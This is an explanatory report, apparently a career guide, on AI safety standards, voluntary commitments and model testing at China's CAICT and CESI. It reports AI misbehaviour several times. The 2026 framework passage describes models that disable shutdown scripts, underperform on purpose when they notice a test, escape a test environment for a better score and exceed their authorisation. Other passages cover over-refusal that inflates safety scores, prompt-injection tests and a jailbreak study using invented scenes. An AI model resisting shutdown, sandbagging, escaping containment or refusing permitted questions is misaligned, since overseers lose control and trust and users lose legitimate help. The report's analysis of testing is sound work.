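# Working on AI safety standards and evaluation at CAICT and CESI in China

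## What CAICT and CESI are and where they stand in Chinese AI regulation

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) are research institutes under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which both promotes and regulates China's technology industry. Their staff draft standards for AI, test AI models and advise officials. CAICT also leads an industry alliance and helps run the voluntary safety commitments of Chinese AI companies.

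People might want to work at CAICT or CESI for different reasons. An engineer might like to test models from many companies instead of one. A lawyer or policy graduate might want to work on rules while they are still drafts. Someone who worries about advanced AI might think the conduct of Chinese developers matters a great deal and want a job close to the officials who regulate them.

The case for working at CAICT or CESI is that staff can influence regulation from within. They work for the ministry, may help write the text that companies follow, and may run the tests that companies want to pass, whereas a university researcher can publish a good test for dangerous behaviour and hope that an official reads the paper. According to CAICT's *产品服务导册* (2021), a guide to its services, CAICT has led the drafting support for 17 national-level policy documents and 112 ministry documents since 2013.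 Those numbers cover everything from 5G to nuisance calls, so they show that CAICT is close to policy drafting in general, but little about its share in AI policy.

Still, neither institute decides much on its own. They draft, test and advise, but other bodies give the approval, so the value of the institutes' inside access depends on who those bodies are.

### Two institutes under one ministry

CAICT and CESI are legally public institutions (事业单位, *shiye danwei*), like state universities and public hospitals. They do work for the state but are not government departments.

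CAICT began in 1957 as the research academy of the old Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. It became the Telecommunications Research Institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998, and its name changed to include MIIT's in 2008, according to its member profile at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain industry group. Besides AI, CAICT still works on telecoms, including 5G and 6G, and on cloud computing, the industrial internet and network security, so a new employee will have many colleagues whose work has nothing to do with AI.

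AI safety work is done mainly in CAICT's AI institute, which has a safety governance department, and in the MIIT Key Laboratory for AI Critical Technology and Applications Evaluation (AICTAE). The most useful account of the laboratory is in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 review by Oliver Guest and Karson Elmgren for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Such key laboratories do research under a ministry's direction and rank below the better-known State Key Laboratories. An expert told Guest and Elmgren that AICTAE handles technical implementation for some AI topics and that CAICT manages the laboratory. They could find no description of AICTAE's work that didn't prominently mention CAICT, and they treated the two as one organization. A candidate should probably treat a vacancy at the laboratory as a vacancy at CAICT.

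CESI was founded in 1963, and its whole purpose is standards work. According to its company profile on the recruitment site Zhaopin, it runs the secretariats of 17 national standards committees. It is also the Chinese point of contact for 55 committees and subcommittees of the international standards bodies IEC and ISO/IEC JTC 1. It may appear in older Chinese documents as the ministry's Fourth Electronics Research Institute. It is harder to identify a single CESI department that works on AI safety, and people from CESI mostly appear in public as committee officers.

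Reliable figures on size are scarce. DevelopmentAid's *CESI*, an entry in a third-party business directory, lists 501 to 1,000 staff, but it's unclear whether that includes the branches in Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Shanghai and Suzhou. No comparable figure for CAICT could be found, and no budget for either institute. Reports from 2026 name Liu Xiangang, Guo Nan and Fan Kefeng as CESI vice presidents, the last two in SESEC's *MIIT Reviewed Electronic Information Standardization for 2025*. SESEC is a European-funded project that follows Chinese standardisation. The current presidents of the two institutes could not be confirmed.

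Both institutes earn money from customers. CAICT offers testing, certification and consulting to governments and companies. CESI sells laboratory tests, calibration, certification and training. The share of either budget that comes from fees is unknown, but commercial work is a significant part of what they do day to day. In 2026, for example, CAICT launched assessments of AI customer-service platforms for marketing, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Guest and Elmgren think that commercial incentives are an important reason why companies take part in CAICT's evaluations, since a good score helps to sell a product. For a prospective tester, this means that companies have a motive to take part even where no law requires it, but also a motive to avoid tests that could embarrass them.

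### Who decides what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is outside MIIT, has the most power over public AI services. It is the country's main online censorship office and its lead regulator of generative AI for the public. Companies must pass a CAC review before they can offer such a product. If China ever blocked a model over safety concerns, Guest and Elmgren expect that CAC would do it.

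MIIT has more say over industrial policy and over standards for its own sector, but it shares responsibility for the national agenda. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the plan for China's AI standards, lists both MIIT and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, CAC's party-side counterpart, among its authors. Committees draft the standards, and CAICT and CESI take part in that work.

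**TC260**, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issues most of the Chinese standards on AI safety. Its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of CAC (SESEC, *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026*, 2026), and its secretariat is CESI (SESEC, *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026*, 2026). So an institute that belongs to MIIT handles the day-to-day work of a committee chaired by a CAC official. That work includes putting drafts out for public comment. At the spring 2026 meeting, the secretariat also released five technical reports on subjects such as AI agents and smart driving. By April 2026, TC260 had published over 400 national standards and was preparing more than 80 others.

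Running the secretariat does not give CESI control over the content of standards. At that same meeting TC260 founded a working group on AI security, WG9, with 89 member organisations, including Microsoft, Siemens and Amazon's cloud business through their Chinese companies. Zhou Bowen, director of the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. One of its projects is a mandatory standard for AI agents, which came from CAC and is being drafted under the lead of the state telecoms company China Mobile. A CESI employee on such a project may know about every comment and compromise without having the final say on any of them.

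**SC42**, the national subcommittee for AI standards, also has its secretariat at CESI, and is closer to MIIT. It sits under TC28, the information technology committee. SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* reports that Xiong Jijun, an MIIT vice minister, became TC28's chair in May 2026, with CESI's Liu Xiangang as secretary-general. SC42 covers AI technology in general. Guest and Elmgren looked at its output in 2024 and found mostly work on development and applications, with less on the safety of advanced AI than at TC260.

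The membership list in SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) is also useful to anyone considering a career around these committees. TC28 has 114 members, including Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu and the Chinese companies of Microsoft and AMD. Thirteen members, including one of the vice chairs, come from the Central Military Commission, the People's Liberation Army or the armed police. CAICT has no seat. Its staff may well contribute to SC42, which has its own membership, but CESI clearly has the stronger position in the parent committee.

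CAICT seems to have its main role in a newer committee, **MIIT/TC1**, which MIIT set up in December 2024 to work on AI standards. According to SESEC, it is the ministry's first such committee. It works on industry standards, which a ministry approves for its own sector, while TC260 and SC42 prepare national ones. According to MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024), it has 41 members and its remit includes testing, datasets, large models and AI risk. Feng reported in *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members* that executives from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei sit on it.

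CAICT probably holds the secretariat of MIIT/TC01, though this is unconfirmed. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* names the secretary-general, Wei Kai, and the head of the secretariat office, Wang Yuntao, but does not give their employer. It also describes how CAICT's AI institute took one of the committee's standards, on tests for AI in robots, and ran a first round of testing with six companies before the standard was published. A host institute would be expected to do this, but a close partner could do it too.

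In its first year, MIIT/TC1 grew to over 800 member organisations and eight working groups, and 88 standards passed working-group review. SESEC compares this with the roughly 80 standards that SC42 had developed by mid-2025 and sees room for competition between the two committees. If CAICT does host MIIT/TC1, then CAICT and CESI could be competing despite belonging to the same ministry, and a job seeker who wants to write general AI standards could choose between them.

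CAICT also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body with no regulatory power. AIIA had more than 500 members by 2021, including universities, but most were large companies that don't specialise in AI. CAICT can use the alliance to bring developers together for discussions, which Guest and Elmgren think probably gives it a good deal of influence over the industry. But CAICT depends on companies' agreement when it works through AIIA, and a company that declines faces no penalty from the alliance comparable to failing a CAC review.

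CAICT is not the only Chinese body working on model testing. In July 2026, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* reported that Chinese authorities had started to build another safety benchmark, covering risks that include data leaks and hallucinations. The national industrial information security centre is behind the benchmark, according to the headline of ITBear's *国家工业信息安全中心启动大模型安全测评基准建设 邀各方共建全维度评测体系* (2026).

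### What "safety" means in a job title

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. A department of "AI *anquan*" can therefore work on what English speakers would call AI safety, AI security or both, and translators have to guess which is meant. The ambiguity is also partly political. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, on the Communist Party's formula that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan writes that this historically meant national security and sovereign control over the technology more than the technical safety of the systems.

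In spring 2026, members of TC260's new AI working group discussed proposals on large models in government offices, AI-written code, training data, the detection of synthetic content, AI agents, and chatbots that imitate human companionship. Several of these proposals have "Cybersecurity Technology" in their titles, including the one on chatbots. In discussing that one, members debated over-reliance on AI and the protection of children, which few people outside China would call cybersecurity.

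The job also includes testing political content. Under TC260's 2024 technical document on generative AI, companies test for political control of model outputs, bias and privacy violations. CAICT's evaluation platform, Fangsheng, includes a category for "public order and morality". A tester who joins to work on dangerous capabilities could instead spend the week testing what a chatbot is allowed to say in public.

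At other times *anquan* means something close to reliability. TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reports that in November 2026 CAICT published a test of how readily 26 models flatter users or give in to them. Western safety researchers study the same fault, which they call sycophancy.

CAICT's work also covers loss of human control, the worry that draws many people to AI safety. A November 2023 CAICT paper on the governance of large models lists it as a risk, along with sexist stereotypes and AI-assisted cyberattacks. A later CAICT report prominently cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on AI "taking over". CAICT's tests have also checked whether models make "appeals for rights" or show "anti-human inclinations", which Guest and Elmgren cautiously read as a possible sign of concern about control. However, a model that asks for rights may be no more likely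 to escape control, and a test of what a model says provides little evidence about what it would do as an agent.

So a candidate can't tell much about the work from the job title, and would do better to ask which risks the team tested or wrote about last year, and for which client or committee.

### The institutes as seen from abroad

The United Kingdom and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, which are government bodies that test advanced models, help with standards and cooperate with other countries. China had no such institute when Guest and Elmgren wrote their review, so they searched public sources in Chinese and English for state-linked bodies that did similar work. They named five as the most promising counterparts. For evaluations they recommended two of these, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, without ranking them. For standards they chose TC260, and they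 thought SC42 might become relevant once it had done more on safety. Their overview has no separate entry for CESI, even though it runs the secretariats of both TC260 and SC42.

The review is useful to a job seeker, but it was meant to help foreign institutes decide whom to talk to, not to show who has power. For example, it calls CAC an undesirable counterpart because of the agency's role in censorship, but also describes CAC as the body most likely to stop a dangerous model.

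In February 2025 China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its equivalent of the foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA is a network of institutions that includes CAICT. According to a note added in August 2025 to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the summary page of the review, CnAISDA is now the official counterpart, and the review had already described most of the institutions in it.

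In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It leaves model testing to members such as CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their evaluations cover risks ranging from harm to China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and his co-authors add that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. CnAISDA's phone number and address are at Tsinghua University, as are many of its best-known experts. Someone who mainly wants to talk to foreign governments about catastrophic risk might therefore do better to apply to Tsinghua, while CAICT is probably the better place for someone who wants to test models.

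## Drafting standards and running the industry's safety commitments

Writing a standard in China usually involves a proposal, project approval, drafting, public comment, expert review and approval of the final text. The drafters may then publish an official interpretation and organise trials. Staff at CAICT and CESI can take part at almost every step, but have much more freedom at some than at others.

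### From proposal to trial use

A proposal sets out what a standard would cover and why the industry needs it. CAICT led the proposal for YD/T 7173-2026, an industry standard on AI risk management, according to its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. Staff probably have the most influence at this stage, because a standard has to be proposed before anyone can improve it, but they can't choose topics freely. In July 2025 MIIT/TC1 published a guide to the structure of AI safety governance standards in the ministry's sector, and a proposal that fits the guide presumably has a better chance. The Standardization Administration of China approves projects for national standards, and MIIT approves those for industry standards in its sector.

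The drafting group comes next and can be very large. GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services, had 41 drafting organisations and 84 named drafters. The published text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists CESI first and also includes DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CAICT is not listed there or in the standard's predecessor, so CESI is the place to look for someone who wants to work on this standard.

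The first three people on the list are Yao Xiangzhen, Hao Chunliang and Zhang Yanting. The same three are listed first in a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI, which TC260's secretariat released in January 2026, and CESI is again the first organisation. The lists don't give affiliations, but the three are probably CESI staff. If so, a small team there seems to lead the drafting of successive TC260 texts, and a new recruit could soon be working on important ones.

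TC260's secretariat publishes drafts for comment, and the drafters then decide which comments to accept. On 15 July 2026, for example, the secretariat released a draft standard on grading the security of AI applications. China Briefing (2026) gives the comment deadline as 13 September 2027 and infers from the long period that the committee expects many comments. The year is probably a misprint, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the release.

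Drafters have less control during expert review and approval, when other people can ask for changes or stop the text. The process can also be slow. The consultation draft of GB/T 45654-2025 dates from May 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration issued the final standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025, about a year and a half after the draft.

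Drafters' work can continue after a standard is approved. MIIT approved YD/T 7173-2026 in July 2026, and CAICT published an interpretation of it on 11 August, as Song Jie (宋婕, 2026) reported in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*. A word like "controllable" can mean many things, so companies will probably follow the interpretation of the institute that led the drafting. CAICT also plans trials in fields such as finance and healthcare to find practices that other companies can copy.

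### A chatbot under GB/T 45654-2025

The standard is meant mainly for generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It is a recommended standard, but it also supports the filing and registration of such services, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble with CAC's review. It covers training data, the model's outputs and the service around the model, sometimes in detail. For example, users should need no more than four clicks from the main screen to stop a company from training on what they type.

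An appendix lists 31 types of risk in five categories. A company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them:

| Category | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
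| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in, say, a medical service | 20 |

The minimums for each type add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that the model should answer, with the latter covering 13 topics, including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The company must update all these questions at least once a month. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week.

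A company building a homework chatbot that works only with Chinese text, for example, would check a sample from each website before using it as training data. If 6% of one forum's sample contained illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company would have to leave the forum out, because the limit is 5%. After filtering the rest of the data, its staff might check 4,000 items by hand and find problems in 120, which would make 97% acceptable, above the standard's required 96%. Software might then check a tenth of the data and find 98.5% acceptable, above the required 98%.

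Now the company tests the chatbot itself. Staff ask it 1,000 questions from the bank and accept 92% of the answers. Software checks the answers to another 1,000 and accepts 91%. Both results are above the required 90%. The chatbot also refuses 291 of 300 questions that it should refuse, or 97%, when the minimum is 95%. But it refuses 24 of 300 questions that it should answer, or 8%, when the maximum is 5%, so it fails the assessment of its outputs despite passing all the other tests. Perhaps it avoids anything to do with Chinese history. The company now has to make it less cautious while still having it refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

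These percentages are averages over many types of risk, which is a serious weakness. Suppose a company's bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them about terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those, and a model that gave a forbidden answer to every one would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The model could also pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions in that test's bank were about terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model that answered all 12 but refused everything else would score 96%. CAC might still catch such a model in its review. A drafter could address the weakness by proposing a separate pass mark for each type of risk, a small change in wording that would matter a lot.

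It's also unclear how closely companies follow the standard. Its translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

### How loss of control moved between documents

The standard grew out of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from 29 February 2024. CESI was the first drafter of that document too, and the document already listed 31 types of risk. Under its passage on long-term risks, companies were to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

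The passage was in both the draft and the document published in February 2024, but it is missing from the national standard of April 2025. The new standard also drops a rule that companies building on another developer's foundation model must use one that has been through the official filing process. Its preface and introduction don't explain either omission.

The passage on catastrophic risks was weak from the start, so its removal doesn't show that drafters can't get such risks into Chinese standards. It was in the general provisions and had no counterpart among the 31 types of risk, so a company could pass every test without doing anything about it. Someone may have objected to the subject, or the drafters may have removed a sentence that nobody could check. Either way, it was removed even though CESI was the first drafter. A drafter who cares about these risks would probably do better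 to write test questions and a pass mark than to add another general warning.

Meanwhile, TC260 covered long-term risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, released in September 2024 to promote agreement on AI safety among governments, companies and researchers. The framework isn't binding, and Geopolitechs' commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as more of a "toolbox". Version 1.0 included the extreme possibility that AI might become self-aware and escape human control. It grouped this risk with AI's indirect effects on society, alongside job losses and electricity use.

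Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, had more practical measures, including kill switches and ways to return to an earlier version of a model. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw in it a growing concern about loss of control, and they called it a standards roadmap. If they are right, its topics may later become projects for people at CESI and CAICT.

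TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, makes preventing loss of control one of its five governing principles. It now also discusses loss of control among the faults of present-day models, which may take permissions nobody gave them, deceive their testers or refuse a user's instructions. It describes reported cases in which models disabled the script that would have shut them down or deliberately performed worse because they had noticed a test, and another in which a model broke out of its test environment into a real outside system to get a better score. An appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents. The 2024 version treated loss of control as a remote scenario, so the new one is a big change and gives a drafter much better grounds for proposing a test of, say, resistance to shutdown.

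The two institutes' contribution to this change is unconfirmed. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of version 2.0 under CAC's guidance. The preface to version 3.0 credits TC260 and unnamed professional bodies, research institutes and companies. CESI probably did at least some of the administrative work, since it runs TC260's secretariat.

### Grading risks under YD/T 7173-2026

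CAICT's own standard on risk management deals more with how a company organises its work than with what a chatbot may say. CAICT wrote it with 22 universities, research institutes and companies, and it was due to take effect on 1 November 2026. It applies to those who develop or use AI, and includes a risk checklist and report templates. A company must identify its risks, analyse how much harm they could do and grade them as low, medium, high or severe. It must treat any unacceptable risk as a hidden danger (隐患), which can be general, moderate or major.

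Song gives examples for the lowest and highest grades. A low risk could cause an organisation small financial losses or limited damage to its reputation. A severe one could stop a key part of the business, leak critical data, cause serious financial damage or ruin the organisation's reputation.

If a shop's chatbot promises 30 customers a discount that doesn't exist, and the shop loses 3,000 yuan by honouring it, the incident would be graded low. If an AI agent at a bank deletes a database, which stops payments for a day and exposes customers' account details, the incident would be graded severe for both the stoppage and the leak. The grade is less clear if the agent stops payments for ten minutes and leaks nothing. It would probably be medium or high, but Song gives no example of either, and CAICT's staff may have to settle such cases in their interpretation and trials.

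The company also needs to be able to control risks in eight areas:

- reliability, for example through methods that align a model with human values and reduce harmful output
- controllability
- safety and security
- fairness
- transparency, including labels or watermarks on AI-generated content
- explainability
- privacy protection
- accountability, including independent audits of how the system runs and what it produces.

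Controllability and independent audits may be the most interesting of these to someone worried about advanced AI. But the published examples of low and severe risks describe damage to organisations, so it is hard to tell how a company should grade a model that helps a stranger make a weapon without harming the company.

### The voluntary commitments

CAICT can also ask companies to make promises, which don't need to go through the approval process for standards. AIIA, the industry alliance that CAICT leads, issued a joint pledge on self-discipline in 2019. AIIA and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, have also collected best practices from companies. CAICT drafted the AI Safety Commitments and published them through AIIA in December 2024.

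The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists 17 companies as the first signatories, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the same number. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and China Mobile. DeepSeek also signed, though the English copy calls it "DeepQuest".

The companies promised to set up safety teams, have experts attack their models before release to find weaknesses, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about their models' limits and research frontier risks. Carnegie finds the text very similar to the commitments that AI companies from several countries made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. However, the Chinese promise on testing covers general abilities and uses such as education, healthcare and law, and doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks. Each company sets its own "realistic" baseline for risk,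 and none promises to hold back a model that fails a test.

CAICT led a revision of the safety commitments in July 2025, which it released with other members of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) compared the two versions. The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth now covers the misuse of AI in high-risk situations but no longer mentions agents or robots, and a new seventh is about international cooperation. The revised text doesn't define frontier risks or mention the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although Yu Xiaohui, then the head of CAICT, warned about such misuse at the meeting where it was released.

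By January 2026, 22 companies had signed the original commitments. The five new signatories were Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. CAICT had begun to collect evidence of compliance in March 2025, and 18 companies disclosed what they were doing that July. CAICT and AIIA published 43 practices on a public website, covering subjects such as safety teams, attack testing and emergency response. Concordia AI found these summaries "relatively generic", with little detail on individual companies.

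The commitments include no fines or other consequences for companies that break them, no deadlines and no outside inspector. They include only a general statement that the signatories accept oversight by "all stakeholders". CAICT's report suggests that tests, regulatory sandboxes and work with third parties could confirm in future whether companies' disclosures are true. For now, CAICT's staff depend on what companies choose to tell them, and probably rely mainly on publicity to hold them to the commitments.

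Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, argue that compliance will be a key sign of how seriously Chinese developers take safety. They report that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, and that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of the Chinese commitments.

A reader replied under their article that this was highly misleading. The reader said that the second round was only a plan for future work, which no company had signed yet, and that DeepSeek had already disclosed how it carried out the original commitments. The reply seems good on DeepSeek, because CAICT's count of 22 signatories is also for the original text, and a company can't be blamed for not signing something that wasn't yet open to sign. The reply is much weaker on compliance, because the companies wrote the disclosures themselves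 and CAICT had not yet checked them.

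## Testing AI models for safety

CAICT can't tell from companies' own disclosures whether their models are safe, so its staff also test models themselves. They have evaluated other organisations' AI since 2018. Their platform for testing large models, Fangsheng, is named after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, one part of the platform is the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT and its industry alliance AIIA launched in 2024. CAICT uses the benchmark for quarterly tests on a single subject and for larger rounds in which companies can earn a certificate.

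### From registration to certificate

A round of testing starts with a public call for participants. In its call for the first safety assessments of 2026, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register and planned the tests for June and July, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. ChinAI is a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeff Ding translates Chinese writing on AI.

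Registering doesn't take much. For a different assessment in 2026, of AI customer-service platforms, CAICT asked companies to scan a QR code and fill in an online form by 30 June. The safety round probably used a similar form, on which a company would say which tests it wanted. CAICT offered tests in five categories:

| Category | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Safety of the AI itself | Safety of models that write code |
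| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of a platform for developing large models |
| AI applications | Safety of AI smartphones |
| AI used for security | Agents that automate security work |
| AI infrastructure | How much of the coding an AI does on its own |

Several of these tests have little to do with dangerous model behaviour. A smartphone test may mostly cover ordinary data security, and a test of security agents may measure how useful they are.

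To test a chatbot, the testers would typically ask it a set of questions, judge each answer and add up the results. Testing an agent takes more work. The testers need to set up tasks and watch what the agent does, because it can do something harmful during a task and still give a harmless final answer.

CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results after the tests, but it doesn't seem to have published any results from the June and July tests by early December 2026. It may have given them to the companies privately, or the work may be late.

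### The AI Safety Benchmark and its two scores

The benchmark has a bank of about 400,000 questions. In the first round, in 2024, CAICT tested eight models with 7,343 questions, or less than 2% of the bank. Using only a small part each time makes sense, since a company that has seen the questions can train its model to answer them.

The questions cover political content, among other things, and an "AI consciousness" category includes the questions about appeals for rights and anti-human inclinations. A model can therefore lose points both for politically unacceptable answers and for answers that express a desire for power.

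CAICT gives each model two scores. The responsibility score is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The safety score also counts questions that the model refuses to answer. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions well, refuses 200 and answers 100 badly has a responsibility score of 70% and a safety score of 90%.

The company could now make the model more cautious:

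| Model | Answered well | Refused | Answered badly | Responsibility score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 200 | 100 | 70% | 90% |
| More cautious | 600 | 350 | 50 | 60% | 95% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The more cautious model refuses 50 questions that the original answered badly, but also 100 that the original answered well. Its safety score rises even though it is less useful. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, so customers learn little from a company that advertises only that score.

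Which score matters more depends on the question. A tester should want a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but refusing a pupil's question about a famine is a failure, which is why GB/T 45654-2025 limits such refusals. Neither score measures how bad the bad answers are. The original model would get 90% whether its 100 bad answers were all tasteless jokes or included a working recipe for a poison.

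### What the tests have found

CAICT has published new results much more regularly than some other Chinese testers. In 2025, Ding checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks for ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. SuperCLUE-Safety's last update was in January 2024 and Flames's was in December 2023, while CAICT was releasing results every quarter.

The subject of CAICT's tests changes from quarter to quarter. For the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested how well seven language models and nine models that also handle images or other media resisted attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. For the first quarter of 2025, it reported only on hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Ding reported in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that all 15 models in CAICT's 2025 hallucination results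 had rates above 10%.

Ding first thought this meant the benchmark was shrinking, but later corrected himself because he had missed a detailed set of July 2025 tests on coding models. These models can do harm by writing insecure code for honest programmers or malware for criminals. CAICT tested two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. It graded the risk of one as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

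It didn't publish each model's grade. Only four of the 15 models got one of the two better grades, so at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been medium or high risk. The totals don't show whether any of DeepSeek's or Zhipu's models were, and a programmer choosing between the 15 models can't tell which two to avoid.

According to ChinAI's summary of CAICT's November 2025 research report on AI safety, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 6% of cases the reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". Testers would miss this if they read only the final answers.

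The report also describes a Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output tripled (a 200% rise) when testers tried to lure it into misbehaving. The summary doesn't include the starting rate, and a rise from 1% to 3% would be much less worrying than one from 20% to 60%.

The newest quarterly results are from the sycophancy test of November 2026. On average, the 26 models gave in to users 9.4% of the time, and the worst did so 25.5% of the time, according to TMTPost. Fourteen models were above 10% and eleven were below 5%, so the average describes almost none of them well. Some developers seem to have the problem largely under control, and it would be useful to know which.

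CAICT has also moved towards testing agents. In April 2026 it started to test "skills", add-ons that an agent can use for particular tasks. According to gmt8press' *China Information and Communications Research Institute initiates the first batch* (2026), the tests use 15 indicators, with over 70 detailed items, to assess whether a skill works reliably, stays under control and follows the rules.

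In October 2026 CAICT published its first assessment of agents that look for vulnerabilities in software. The testers followed an agent as it got the code, worked out where an attacker could get in, checked that a suspected weakness was real and wrote a report. The 12 requirements covered the range of targets, the difficulty of the tasks, the degree of automation and the accuracy of the findings. The first product to pass was Tulongfeng (图龙锋), from the Chinese security company 360, as reported in 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026). 360 says the system has found over 15,000 vulnerabilities, including one that had been in Windows for five years.

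This mainly tests ability, which would matter to a customer who wants to fix its own software. But an agent that is good at finding weaknesses is also useful to attackers, and none of the four areas covers whether the agent stays out of systems it has no permission to touch. CAICT has studied this separately and found that some frontier models exceed their authorisation under certain test conditions.

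### What CESI tests

CESI's best-known tests of large models are conformity assessments, which check a model against a national standard. Models either pass or fail, whereas CAICT's benchmark gives scores that people can compare. The first models to pass, in December 2023, came from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and 360. CESI assessed their general abilities and intelligence as well as their safety.

Safety was only one part of the assessment, and it's unclear how large a part. CESI doesn't seem to have published the questions, the pass marks or the weight of each area. A pass would be weak evidence that a model was safe if good general abilities could make up for poor safety, and stronger evidence if the model had to pass each area separately.

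CESI would be well placed to test chatbots against GB/T 45654-2025, since it led the drafting of that standard and its staff know what the requirements were intended to mean. Whether CESI sells such a test is unconfirmed. A candidate for a testing job there may want to ask which standard the team tests against, because testing model performance is very different work from testing safety.

### How much the results are worth

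CAICT rarely says which model got which result, and this is the most obvious weakness in its reporting. It named 360's product when the product passed, but didn't name the two high-risk coding models or the most sycophantic chatbot. This protects companies that do badly and makes it hard for customers or journalists to put pressure on them.

CAICT may have good reasons for this. Some companies that take part for commercial reasons would probably stay away if a bad result became public. A developer can also fix a fault privately, as long as CAICT tells it the result. And in some cases CAICT doesn't need permission to test a model, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu publish the weights of many of their models, and anyone with enough computing power can test those.

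Other Chinese testers have been more open. In July 2026 the data company Dongbi (东壁科技数据) and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published a ranking of 38 Chinese and foreign models, which they had tested with 313 high-risk questions about science and technology. Direct requests succeeded 7.6% of the time, according to 中国科学报's *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (2026). When the testers hid the request in an invented scene and added examples of the answer they wanted, the success rate was 53.8%. Rankings can therefore be published in China, though a company and a university risk less by doing so than an institute that depends on the industry's cooperation.

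CAICT has also published little on catastrophic misuse. Its public results are mostly about hallucination, sycophancy, insecure code and attacks that get round a model's safeguards. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench, by contrast, includes questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. CAICT might be testing for such risks without publishing the results, but outsiders can't check. One reason not to publish the details is that they could help someone choose a model to misuse.

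Another problem is that models change after they are certified. If a company got a certificate in August, updated the model in September and gave it access to customers' bank accounts in October, the certificate would still be about the August model.

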